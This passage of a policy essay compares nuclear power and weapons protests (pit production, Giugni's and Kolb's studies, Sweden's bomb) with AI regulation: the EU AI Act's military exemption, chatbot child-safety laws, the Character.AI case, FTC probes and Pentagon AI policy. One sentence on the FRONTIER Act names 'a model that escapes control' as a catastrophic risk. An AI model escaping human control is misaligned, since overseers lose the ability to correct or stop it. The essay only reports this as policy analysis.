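which comes to about 30 percent after 21 years. The number of American warheads fell faster than that, by more than three-quarters from 1989 to 2010, and engineers could move tritium from retired warheads into the remaining ones. If the arsenal had stayed at its 1989 size, the government would have needed a tritium reactor within a few years, whatever the neighbors thought. Since 2003 it has made new tritium at Watts Bar, a power station in Tennessee that also sells electricity to the public.

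### Pits again

In 1996 the government gave the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico the job of making pits, with a limit of 20 a year. Los Alamos made about 30 between 2007 and 2011 and then stopped. In 2018 the NNSA announced a plan to make at least 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. Federal law requires 80 a year by 2030, but the agency will miss that deadline because the Savannah River plant won't be ready.

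The agency argues mainly that nearly all of today's pits date from 1978 to 1989 and that nobody knows exactly how plutonium ages. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits should last at least 100 years. In 2019 it nevertheless urged the government to restore production "as expeditiously as possible". The NNSA released a three-page summary of JASON's latest study in August 2026. The study again found that plutonium is aging slowly and poses no imminent risk, and it still recommended restoring production, but with less urgency. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that the JASON study weakens the case for 80 pits a year and that hurrying will endanger workers and encourage an arms race.

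At 80 a year, replacing the pits in all of the roughly 3,700 stockpiled warheads would take 46 years. To finish before the newest pits turn 100, in 2089, the government would have to start in about 2043. It would be reckless to wait until then to learn how to make pits, since restoring the skill has already taken decades. But aging alone doesn't explain the current pace. The agency also wants new pits for the W87-1, a warhead for the Sentinel missile.

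Opponents again used the environmental law of 1970. In 2021 four groups, including Savannah River Site Watch and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, sued over the decision to use two sites. In September 2024 a federal judge in South Carolina, Mary Geiger Lewis, ruled that the government had broken the law by choosing that plan without properly considering the alternatives. She did not order the work to stop, but told the parties to negotiate.

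Under a settlement in January 2025, the NNSA agreed to complete a nationwide environmental review within two and a half years. Arms Control Today's *NNSA Assessing Environmental Impact of Pit Production* cites the plaintiffs as saying that the agency also had to halt all preparations for production at Savannah River until the review was complete. That probably overstates the restriction, because construction at the site continued. Work at Los Alamos also continued.

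In April 2026, the NNSA published a draft of the review, which compared using both sites, using only one, and leaving things as they were. The agency still preferred using both. The draft also considered making up to 205 pits a year, according to *Why Expanded Plutonium Pit Production is Wrong* (2026), a briefing by Tri-Valley CAREs, another of the groups that sued. The public could speak at five hearings in May and send comments until July 16. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the review a "legal fig leaf" for decisions already made (press release, 2026). In August, Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued again, this time to obtain a study of pit production that the government had withheld (Horwath 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*).

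The agency committed itself further before the final review was complete. In October 2026 it set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). In 2021 it had expected the whole project to cost at most $11.1 billion. Other parts of the complex are also resuming work. In November the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the government could again produce a special alloy for warheads.

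The final review is due by July 2027. The plaintiffs have already won hearings, documents and some delay. They may win more if the review is careless, but the National Environmental Policy Act only requires the government to consider alternatives, not to choose one.

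## Why military programs were harder to stop: the explanations compared

Opponents of nuclear programs in the United States and Europe helped stop reactors, atmospheric bomb tests, a plan for 4,600 missile shelters and the production of warhead cores, but they never got a government to give up an arsenal. At least six explanations could account for the difference. These explanations are hard to test separately because a typical weapons program differs from a typical power station in all six respects.

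### Six explanations

Strategic stakes are the simplest explanation. A government that believes its weapons prevent an invasion will put up with large protests, lost votes and enormous costs to keep them, and few governments feel that way about a power station. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence that the stakes were high is that the government kept its weapons program.

Another possible explanation is that opponents of weapons had too few chances to intervene. Outsiders could contest a utility's permits and rates, but a missile mainly needs a yearly vote in Congress. If so, opponents would have done about as well against weapons as they did against reactors if weapons had needed the same permits.

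Secrecy can keep people from learning about a hazard, and it can also keep a court from acting on one, as in the Hawaiian case about the Navy's weapons storage.

Then there is the question of who pays. Delay could bankrupt a utility that had borrowed to build. Taxpayers pay for a weapon, so a delay makes it more expensive without frightening off any lenders. (AI is different here, since private investors pay for most of the models that armed forces buy.)

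A country may also refuse to stop unless its rival stops too. Long Island could safely close Shoreham while Connecticut kept its reactors running, but the United States would have taken a risk by scrapping missiles while the Soviet Union kept its own. Even if both governments preferred a world without the missiles, each might want to keep its own whatever the other did. A campaign for a treaty therefore has to persuade both governments. If it had a one-in-three chance with each, and the two decisions were independent, its chance of persuading both would be one in nine. In practice, an offer by one side makes it easier for the other to agree, but Soviet citizens could not campaign freely until the late 1980s.

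Finally, a country without reactors can generate electricity from coal or gas, or import it, but people who believe in nuclear deterrence think nothing can replace nuclear weapons.

The table compares these explanations with nine cases. "Fits" means the obstacle was present when a program survived, or absent when one stopped. The entries are judgments, and some are arguable.

| Case and outcome | Stakes | Few access points | Secrecy | Public money | Rival must stop | No substitute |
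|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American power stations: orders ended | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Italian power stations: closed | fits | fits | fits | fails | fits | fits |
| US Navy reactors: continued | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits | partly |
| MX shelters: dropped | fails | fits | fits | fails | fails | fits |
| Missiles in West Germany, 1983: deployed | fits | fits | fails | fits | fits | partly |
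| US bombs in Germany, 2010: kept | partly | fits | partly | fits | fits | fails |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963: banned | partly | fails | fits | fails | fits | fits |
| American tests, 1992: halted | fits | partly | partly | fails | fits | partly |
| US weapons factories, 1987–89: stopped | fails | fits | fits | fails | fails | fits |

American nuclear power stations fit every explanation, and the Navy's reactors nearly do. Comparing only those two cannot show which explanation is right, so cases that fit some explanations but not others are more informative.

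Public funding is the weakest explanation. Taxpayers paid for the missile shelters, the tests and the weapons factories, yet all of them stopped. Italy's reactors belonged to a state company and closed anyway. But public funding probably explains why delay alone so rarely killed a military project. The main owner of the Seabrook nuclear power plant went bankrupt waiting for a license. The plutonium plant at Savannah River has more than doubled in cost, and the government has raised the budget.

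Access points explain the difference much better. The weapons factories are the closest thing to an experiment, because the plants, their owner and their purpose stayed the same while the law changed. The government inspected its own plants for more than thirty years. Then a court applied hazardous-waste law to Oak Ridge, and five years later the FBI searched Rocky Flats and the production of warhead cores ended. But access doesn't explain every shutdown, since accidents and bad management closed the plutonium and tritium reactors. It explains the 1963 test ban even less, because mothers who worried about strontium in milk had no hearing to attend or permit to challenge.

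The test ban, the INF Treaty and the halt to American testing in 1992 make more sense as cases where the rival agreed to stop. Bromley and Rosenberg, in *After Exterminism*, note the paradox that the INF Treaty met the central demand of Western Europe's peace movement after protest had failed politically in every relevant country. This is less surprising if Soviet agreement had been the missing condition.

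The shelters and the factories don't fit the strategic explanation, because the United States gave them up while the Soviet Union was still building missiles. It could do without them because it had silos for the MX and more plutonium than it needed, just as it had been able to move its tests underground. In most of the military cases where opponents won something, the government had another way to do much of the same job. The strategic explanation therefore seems right about whole arsenals but often wrong about a particular missile, test or factory.

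The American nuclear bombs in Germany are an exception. Other American weapons could hit the same targets, but eastern members of NATO valued the bombs as evidence that the United States would defend them.

### Three movements in three countries

A table of chosen cases can't settle the matter, partly because people remember famous campaigns better than obscure failures. Marco Giugni, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, made a more systematic comparison in *Social protest and policy change* (2004), following the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. He used "antinuclear" for the movement against nuclear power stations and counted protests against nuclear weapons as part of the peace movement.

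Giugni expected the movements' success to depend on what they demanded, and he sorted their demands along two dimensions. The first is how much a demand threatens the core interests of the state. Researchers call an issue high-profile when a government thinks such an interest is at risk, because of the money or power at stake, the effect on elections or the national interest. The second is how freely a government can act. It usually has more room in domestic policy than in foreign policy, where other states limit its choices. Most environmental demands are low-profile and domestic, while nuclear power is high-profile and domestic. Peace movements have both disadvantages, since they challenge a core interest in an area that also depends on other countries.

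The results followed that order. The ecology movement affected policy most, the antinuclear movement had some effect, and Giugni could detect no effect from the peace movement in any of the three countries.

*Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) explains the American part in detail. Giugni counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* and compared each year's total with the change in policy a year later. He measured policy by defense's share of federal spending for the peace movement, by nuclear power's share of electricity and the number of construction permits for the antinuclear movement, and by environmental spending for the ecology movement.

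Protest alone got none of the three movements what they wanted. Ecology protests seemed to work when politicians were also speaking up for the environment, and antinuclear protests when the public was turning against reactors. Peace protests tended to precede higher defense spending, but they are unlikely to have caused it. Reagan's buildup gave people a reason to march, and spending kept rising for several years. Peace protests also tended to precede more pro-peace statements by politicians, much as Reagan changed his language during the freeze campaign.

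These American results support only half of the theory. Demands in domestic policy did better than demands in foreign policy, but within domestic policy Giugni found little if any difference between high-profile and low-profile issues. This gives more support to the idea that a rival must stop too than to the idea that core interests decide everything.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Each regression relates one series to one other, with at most 20 yearly observations and no controls. The main results, for protest combined with allies or public opinion, are 25 coefficients. Giugni uses a 10 percent significance level, so two or three of them should be significant by chance. Six were, including one in the direction opposite to what the movement wanted.

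### Thirty periods of protest

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalyzed the data from all three countries using a method designed for small numbers of cases. They picked out 30 periods in which a movement in one country protested clearly more or clearly less than usual, such as the Italian ecology movement from 1984 to 1988. They then reduced each period to yes-or-no answers on whether protest was high, whether public opinion was favorable, whether the movement had strong allies in parliament, and whether policy clearly changed direction afterward. They allowed two years for environmental and military policy to change and five for nuclear power, because plants take long to build.

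Counting up their 30 periods gives this result:

| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 |
| Antinuclear (power stations) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |

Environmental policy changed only after periods of heavy protest. The amount of protest made no visible difference to nuclear power policy. Military policy was much more likely to change when the peace movement was quiet.

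The peace result could be luck. Policy changed after six of the 13 periods. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* periods out of *n*. If the six changes had fallen at random, the chance that no more than one would follow a period of high protest is

[C(6,0) × C(7,6) + C(6,1) × C(7,5)] / C(13,6) = 133/1716 ≈ 0.08

Even this treats the periods as independent, although the end of the Cold War affected all three countries.

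The dates suggest that international tension explains the pattern better than luck or counterproductive marches. Three of the six periods of heavy peace protest were 1981–83, one in each country, when the Cold War was at its most tense in years. Two others came around the Gulf War of 1991. People were marching because governments were arming or fighting. Three of the five changes in quiet periods followed the late 1980s or early 1990s, when governments had less reason to spend on defense whatever protesters did. The one change after heavy protest was in Switzerland in 1989–91, and it too coincided with the end of the Cold War. In November 1989 more than a third of Swiss voters supported abolishing the army.

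Italy and Switzerland changed their nuclear power policies by different routes. Italians protested heavily after Chernobyl in 1986 and voted against nuclear power the next year, although their movement had few allies in parliament. The Swiss movement was past its peak by 1988, but it had parliamentary allies, and in 1990 voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants. In both countries, the public was hostile to nuclear power and could vote on it in a referendum.

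A small change in the coding could alter some of these findings. Giugni and Yamasaki chose their cutoff for strong allies partly because it left no contradictory cases, and they used other cutoffs when they compared countries. As a result, the Italian ecology movement of 1984–88 is coded as having strong allies in only one half of their study. The counts of protest and policy change in the table don't depend on these cutoffs.

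### What spending and electricity figures miss

The choice of outcomes matters more. Giugni and Yamasaki list the American antinuclear movement of 1977–79 as a case of heavy protest and no change. Yet in those years utilities stopped ordering reactors and cancelled many earlier orders, while output kept rising as plants already under construction were finished. The largest retreat from nuclear power in any country therefore counts as a failure for its opponents. Construction permits would be a better measure, but the regulator issued almost none after the 1970s, so there is little variation to study.

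Defense budgets are an even blunter measure of nuclear weapons policy. Nuclear forces take up so little of the American defense budget that Congress could halve the MX force without visibly changing the total. Measuring spending also leaves out treaties. The INF Treaty removed the cruise missiles from Sicily, but by this measure the Italian peace protests of 1981–83 changed nothing, because military spending did not shift the way the protesters wanted within two years.

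Giugni used spending as a measure because dollar amounts are easier to compare from year to year than laws, which may transform a policy or barely change it. He conceded that defense spending was a less direct measure than the ones he used for the other movements. His finding about peace movements is fairly good evidence that they didn't reduce military budgets, but much weaker evidence about their effect on arms control.

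Felix Kolb, a German political scientist, makes a similar objection in *Protest and Opportunities*. He argues that researchers who define political outcomes too narrowly are likely to miss important effects, and he includes Giugni's work among his examples. Switzerland got 37 percent of its electricity from reactors and Canada only 12 percent, even though opponents had stopped much more of the planned program in Switzerland.

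### How political systems affected power-plant protests

If access points matter, opponents should have done better in countries that offered more of them. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared protests against nuclear power stations in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He distinguished between how open a political system is to new demands and how well it can carry out its policies. He classed Sweden and the United States as open, and France and West Germany as more closed. France and Sweden could carry out their plans, while the American and West German governments often could not, because courts, agencies and states could obstruct them.

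This helps explain why opponents in West Germany could delay plants even though the government did not welcome their views. The delays mattered more than the verdicts, since no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's license when Kitschelt wrote. The ruling against Mülheim-Kärlich came two years later.

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* (2006), Kolb widened the comparison to 18 countries. He estimated how many reactors each country's industry had intended to run before Chernobyl and what share of them never opened or had to close. The share was 100 percent in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. It was 60 percent in the Netherlands, 44 percent in Switzerland, 40 percent in the United States, 34 percent in West Germany and 25 percent in Italy. It was zero in Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

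He then ranked the countries on several possible causes and calculated how well each ranking matched the outcomes. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

| Possible cause | All 18 countries | Without the four that had no nuclear program to abandon |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict among political leaders | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Public opposition | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Openness of political institutions | 0.11 | 0.51 |
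| Strength of the movement | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 | −0.27 |

The relationships for movement strength and imported energy are too weak to distinguish from chance. So is the one for openness across the full group, but it becomes clear when Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway are excluded. Opponents in those four countries only had to prevent a first reactor, and they succeeded every time. Kolb's explanation is that the governments had not yet sunk much money into nuclear power and could drop it cheaply. In countries already committed to it, opponents needed ways to obstruct individual plants.

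The weak result for imported energy is a problem for the idea that reactors were easy to give up because electricity has other sources. If that were the main reason, countries with little fuel of their own should have held on to nuclear power more firmly. Kitschelt reached a similar conclusion about the related theory that France's government protected its nuclear industry because the country lacked strong energy companies. West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, but their governments didn't manage to protect the nuclear industry.

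The French government ran its civilian nuclear program somewhat like a military one, and the program turned out to be almost as hard to stop as a military one. Kolb gives the French antinuclear movement his highest score for strength, the same as West Germany's, but it had almost no effect on the national program. The power stations belonged to a state-owned utility, the major parties mostly agreed on them, and opponents had few places to challenge them. Activists sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and nearly always lost. Yet France could have closed its plants without waiting for a rival country to do so first. It did have a real stake in nuclear power, which it saw as a way to depend less on foreign oil, but national survival was hardly at risk.

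The six explanations leave out conflict among leaders, the subject of Kolb's strongest result. Opponents of weapons did best when people in power already disagreed. The Joint Chiefs were split over dense pack before Congress refused to fund the MX, and Dutch Christian Democrats were split over the cruise missiles. Leaders argue about power stations fairly often, but they are more likely to agree on the need for a nuclear arsenal.

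There are three reasons to treat this evidence cautiously. Kolb gave a country his top score for conflict if a major party opposed new reactors, which is already close to the result he wanted to explain. His estimates of stopped reactors also include plants that utilities dropped because demand grew more slowly than forecast, although he argues that protests had helped to make those plants late and expensive. Finally, he and Kitschelt disagree about what counts as openness. Kolb's index, which includes federalism and strong courts, ranks West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the most closed, whereas Kitschelt ranked them the other way around.

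### Sweden's abandoned bomb

Sweden is a harder test for the strategic explanation. It was neutral, had no formal allies and lay close to the Soviet Union, so it had about as good a reason to want a bomb as any country in Europe. It worked toward one for two decades but gave up in the 1960s, while going ahead with power reactors.

Sweden's military research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. Two years later the government and private companies set up AB Atomenergi to develop reactors. They planned to use unenriched Swedish uranium and heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons, so that Sweden would not depend on foreign fuel. Such reactors can also produce plutonium for weapons, so one program could serve civilian and military purposes. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. The officers who supported him mainly wanted small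 ones to use against an invasion fleet and the ports it sailed from.

Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned toward building a Swedish bomb, but his Social Democrats were badly split. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, came out against it in 1956, and Östen Undén, the foreign minister, opposed it too. A 1957 poll found about 40 percent of the public in favor and 36 percent against. In 1958 writers and other activists founded a national campaign against the bomb, and public opinion moved steadily in their direction.

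Erlander feared that a decision either way would damage the party. In 1959 a party committee, with Olof Palme as its secretary, recommended waiting. The government funded research on protection against nuclear weapons but refused to fund their design. "Protection" could be interpreted broadly, and the scientists kept learning how bombs work.

The delay hurt supporters of a Swedish bomb. The armed forces would have had to give up some conventional weapons to help pay for it, and by the early 1960s the air force needed money for a new combat aircraft, the Viggen. Officers also began to doubt that a few small bombs would deter a superpower, which could respond by destroying Swedish cities. By 1965 the supreme commander was no longer asking for nuclear weapons.

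American policy also discouraged a Swedish bomb. The United States offered cheap enriched uranium for civilian use, with inspections to keep it out of weapons. Swedish utilities preferred the ordinary-water reactors that ran on this fuel, and they ordered the first large one, Oskarshamn 1, in 1965. Marviken, a heavy-water plant that could have supplied plutonium, never opened. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration had also secretly decided that the United States should be ready to help Sweden resist a Soviet attack. Historians disagree about how much Swedish leaders knew of this, but Swedish military planners assumed that NATO would keep most Soviet forces busy. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its last nuclear weapons research ended in 1972.

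Domestic opposition explains much of the delay. In 1958 and 1959 the supreme commander still wanted the bomb, the scientists thought they could build it, and the split in the governing party was the main thing holding Erlander back. Domestic opposition is a less convincing explanation for the final decision, because by then the officers had changed their minds. Cost seems to have mattered most to them, and if they expected American help, they had less reason to worry about going without a bomb.

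But the delay may still have been decisive. If Erlander had said yes in 1958, Sweden might have had a few bombs before its officers lost interest. Giving them up would probably have been much harder because, as Kolb found with power stations, it is easier to stop a program before it starts than to end one that a country has already paid for. None of the governments that faced the freeze campaign or the European missile protests was deciding, as Sweden had been, whether to build its first bomb.

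The strategic explanation still holds in a weaker form. The Soviet threat remained in the 1960s, but Swedish leaders changed their view of whether a Swedish bomb would help against it. They could do so partly because another country's nuclear weapons helped protect Sweden from the Soviet Union.

Sweden's nuclear power program fared much better than its weapons program. The country had 12 power reactors by 1985, and by Kolb's estimate opponents had prevented less than 8 percent of the planned program. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close all the reactors by 2010, but it later dropped the deadline, and six are still running.

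## AI laws and public pressure: consumer products covered, military use exempt

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law, covers civilian AI but exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The United States has no comparable federal law. Apart from local disputes over data centers, public pressure there has mostly concerned consumer products, especially chatbots that children use. Attempts to restrain the Pentagon's use of AI have mainly produced reports to Congress and internal rules that a defense secretary can change.

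### Two European exemptions

A national-security exemption removes military, defense or intelligence uses from a law's scope. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies no matter who runs the system, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only military systems. National governments added an exemption for national security during the negotiations, over the objections of human rights groups. The act's preamble argues that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and that international law is a better framework for regulating military AI. The lack of a treaty on military AI weakens the second argument.

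The exemption covers even practices that the act otherwise bans. For example, a company may not use AI to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, but an intelligence service could do so for national security without breaking the act. Human rights law would still apply to the service.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defense entirely. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

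### One model sold to the public and to a defense ministry

Suppose a company sells a large general-purpose model to two customers in the EU. The public uses it as a chatbot, and a defense ministry uses it to pick out targets in drone footage. Later the ministry lends its version to the police, who use it to judge how reliable a piece of evidence is. The AI Act attaches different duties to each step:

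| Activity | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The company offers the model in the EU | Document the model, summarize its training data publicly and adopt a copyright policy. For the most powerful models, also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |
| The public uses the chatbot | The company must make clear that users are talking to a machine and mark generated content as artificial |
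| The ministry picks out targets | None |
| The police assess evidence | Follow the rules for high-risk systems, which include keeping records and having a person oversee the system |

A defence ministry can ignore the EU AI Act when it uses a commercial model to choose targets, but the company selling the model still had to test it because the public can buy it too. A system built only for the ministry would be exempt. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, so lawyers could argue about whether the company's duties would apply to a model sold only to the ministry.

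Unlike most reactors, a general-purpose model can easily serve military and civilian customers at once, so the AI Act has to base its military exemption on how people use a system. That makes the exemption harder to enforce than the one for submarine reactors. An inspector can see whether a reactor is in a submarine, but cannot tell from the software itself whether a defence ministry or the police are using it.

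### Chatbots and children

American states have moved fastest on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires these services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has special rules for users the company knows are minors. The chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the company must take steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

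On the day he signed that law, California Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might keep minors from using chatbots at all.

Even politicians who want to override state AI laws have mostly left alone those that protect children or regulate companion chatbots. In December 2025 President Trump asked his aides to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but told them to spare child-safety protections. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes a House draft from June 2026 that could have overridden state duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but not laws on companion chatbots. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the following month, would also have blocked new state rules on catastrophic risk while letting states protect minors. The 1983 ruling on California's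 reactor moratorium divided authority between the federal government and the states in a similar way.

In June 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to protect children by requiring safer chatbot designs and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

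State laws cover more than chatbots. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, with rules on transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But California's law excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", which exempts most military use.

### The collapse of Character.AI

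Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, is the clearest case of a consumer AI business failing after a public backlash, though it is uncertain how much the backlash contributed to the failure.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families also sued. The companies agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

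The lawsuits still made the danger public and gave parents a say they would not otherwise have had. Garcia and other parents testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and Garcia supported California's chatbot law. Like the mothers in Women Strike for Peace, these parents were hard for politicians to dismiss, but they also had a company they could sue.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court had ordered the change. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, so publicity and the threat of regulation probably mattered more than any single ruling. Mass protest played little part, since there were no large marches against chatbots.

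Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The market is a plausible explanation. The company's founders had left for Google in August 2024, before Garcia sued, and it had to compete with general chatbots from much richer firms. The lawsuits must have made its position worse, since lawsuits cost money and frighten investors, but a small company that had lost its founders and then shut out its youngest users might well have failed without them.

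Bankruptcy did not shut down the service either. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of what investors once thought the company was worth. The sale still needed court approval. Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, said the service would keep running.

Public officials affected the terms of the sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the attorneys general's objection in November, and Character.AI later said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

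### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, acted on the same concern about children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots.

The FTC's 2026 investigation covers more than children. The agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received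 similar demands.

The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law. It can ask whether Anthropic misled its customers about a model's safety, but it has no authority over the Pentagon, so it cannot question an officer's decision to rely on that model.

### Attempts to restrain military AI

The Pentagon wrote its own main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

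So far, Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. The Pentagon must tell Congress when the directive changes and report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that moved the Pentagon toward fewer restrictions. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, a demand at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He argued in the strategy that moving too slowly was riskier than using models that do not always do what people intend.

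Several senators responded with bills. In March, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed limits on autonomous killing, domestic mass surveillance, and the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In June, Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, which would require a clear chain of command for strikes that use AI and restrict domestic mass surveillance, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* notes that the bill covers both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

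Schiff timed his bill for the defense authorization act, the obvious place for such rules because Congress passes one every year. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, published in July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's interest but thought the proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), published on October 22, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong limits into the fiscal 2027 bill. By then supporters had persuaded some senators to write bills, but none had become law.

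Outsiders also have less access to the courts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that borrows from nuclear regulation, warns that legal protections for weapons makers can shield AI companies when their models fail. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed known dangers. The ruling might not protect a company that sold the Pentagon an ordinary commercial model, because the government would not have approved the design. Even so, a family harmed by a military system would have a much harder case than Garcia's, and foreign victims of American strikes have almost never won compensation in American courts.

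International talks on autonomous weapons have been slow. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly backed further work on the subject by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution the year before, voted no, as did Russia. The large majority matters less because the countries that voted no include some of those most able to build the weapons.

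### What people tell pollsters

The available polls don't support the idea that the public fears consumer AI more than military AI, which would be one explanation for the difference. However, their questions are very different.

The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Worry has not faded since then, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found just before the midterm elections that most adults wanted AI to develop more slowly.

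The broadest survey on military AI dates from late 2020, when Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries about weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention". About three in five opposed their use in war and about one in five supported it. A majority of Americans were opposed. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned the survey, and its question described a fully autonomous weapon, the kind people are most likely to reject. Many might accept software that only sorts intelligence reports.

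In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave groups of Americans different descriptions of autonomous weapons. People were more willing to support developing the weapons if other countries were doing so, and more willing to support using them if they would protect American troops. A government can nearly always make both arguments for a weapon, but a company defending a chatbot for teenagers can make little use of either.

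People therefore probably dislike both consumer and military uses of AI but find it easier to act against the consumer uses. Germans opposed the American nuclear bombs at Büchel for years without much effect on policy. Most people will also never see a targeting system the way a parent can see a chatbot on a child's phone.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon have to decide how far a general AI law should apply to defense. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier models. None has become law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

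The FRONTIER Act began as a joint effort by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

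The July text has no general national-security exemption, but several of its clauses would have much the same effect. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", the same phrase as in California's law. If the military lawfully used a model in an attack that killed a hundred people, the bill would not count those deaths as a catastrophe the developer should have prevented.

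Suppose the company that sells one model to two customers now has the Pentagon as its second customer. Under the July bill, the company would have to publish a report on the model's risks before offering it to the public. If it supplied the model to the Pentagon first, under a secrecy agreement made for national security reasons, it could delay publishing the report until it sold the model openly, but it would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department. This is stricter than the rule the Supreme Court accepted for the Navy's weapons storage in Hawaii, because an official outside the Pentagon would see the report, though the public would see no more than it did in that case.

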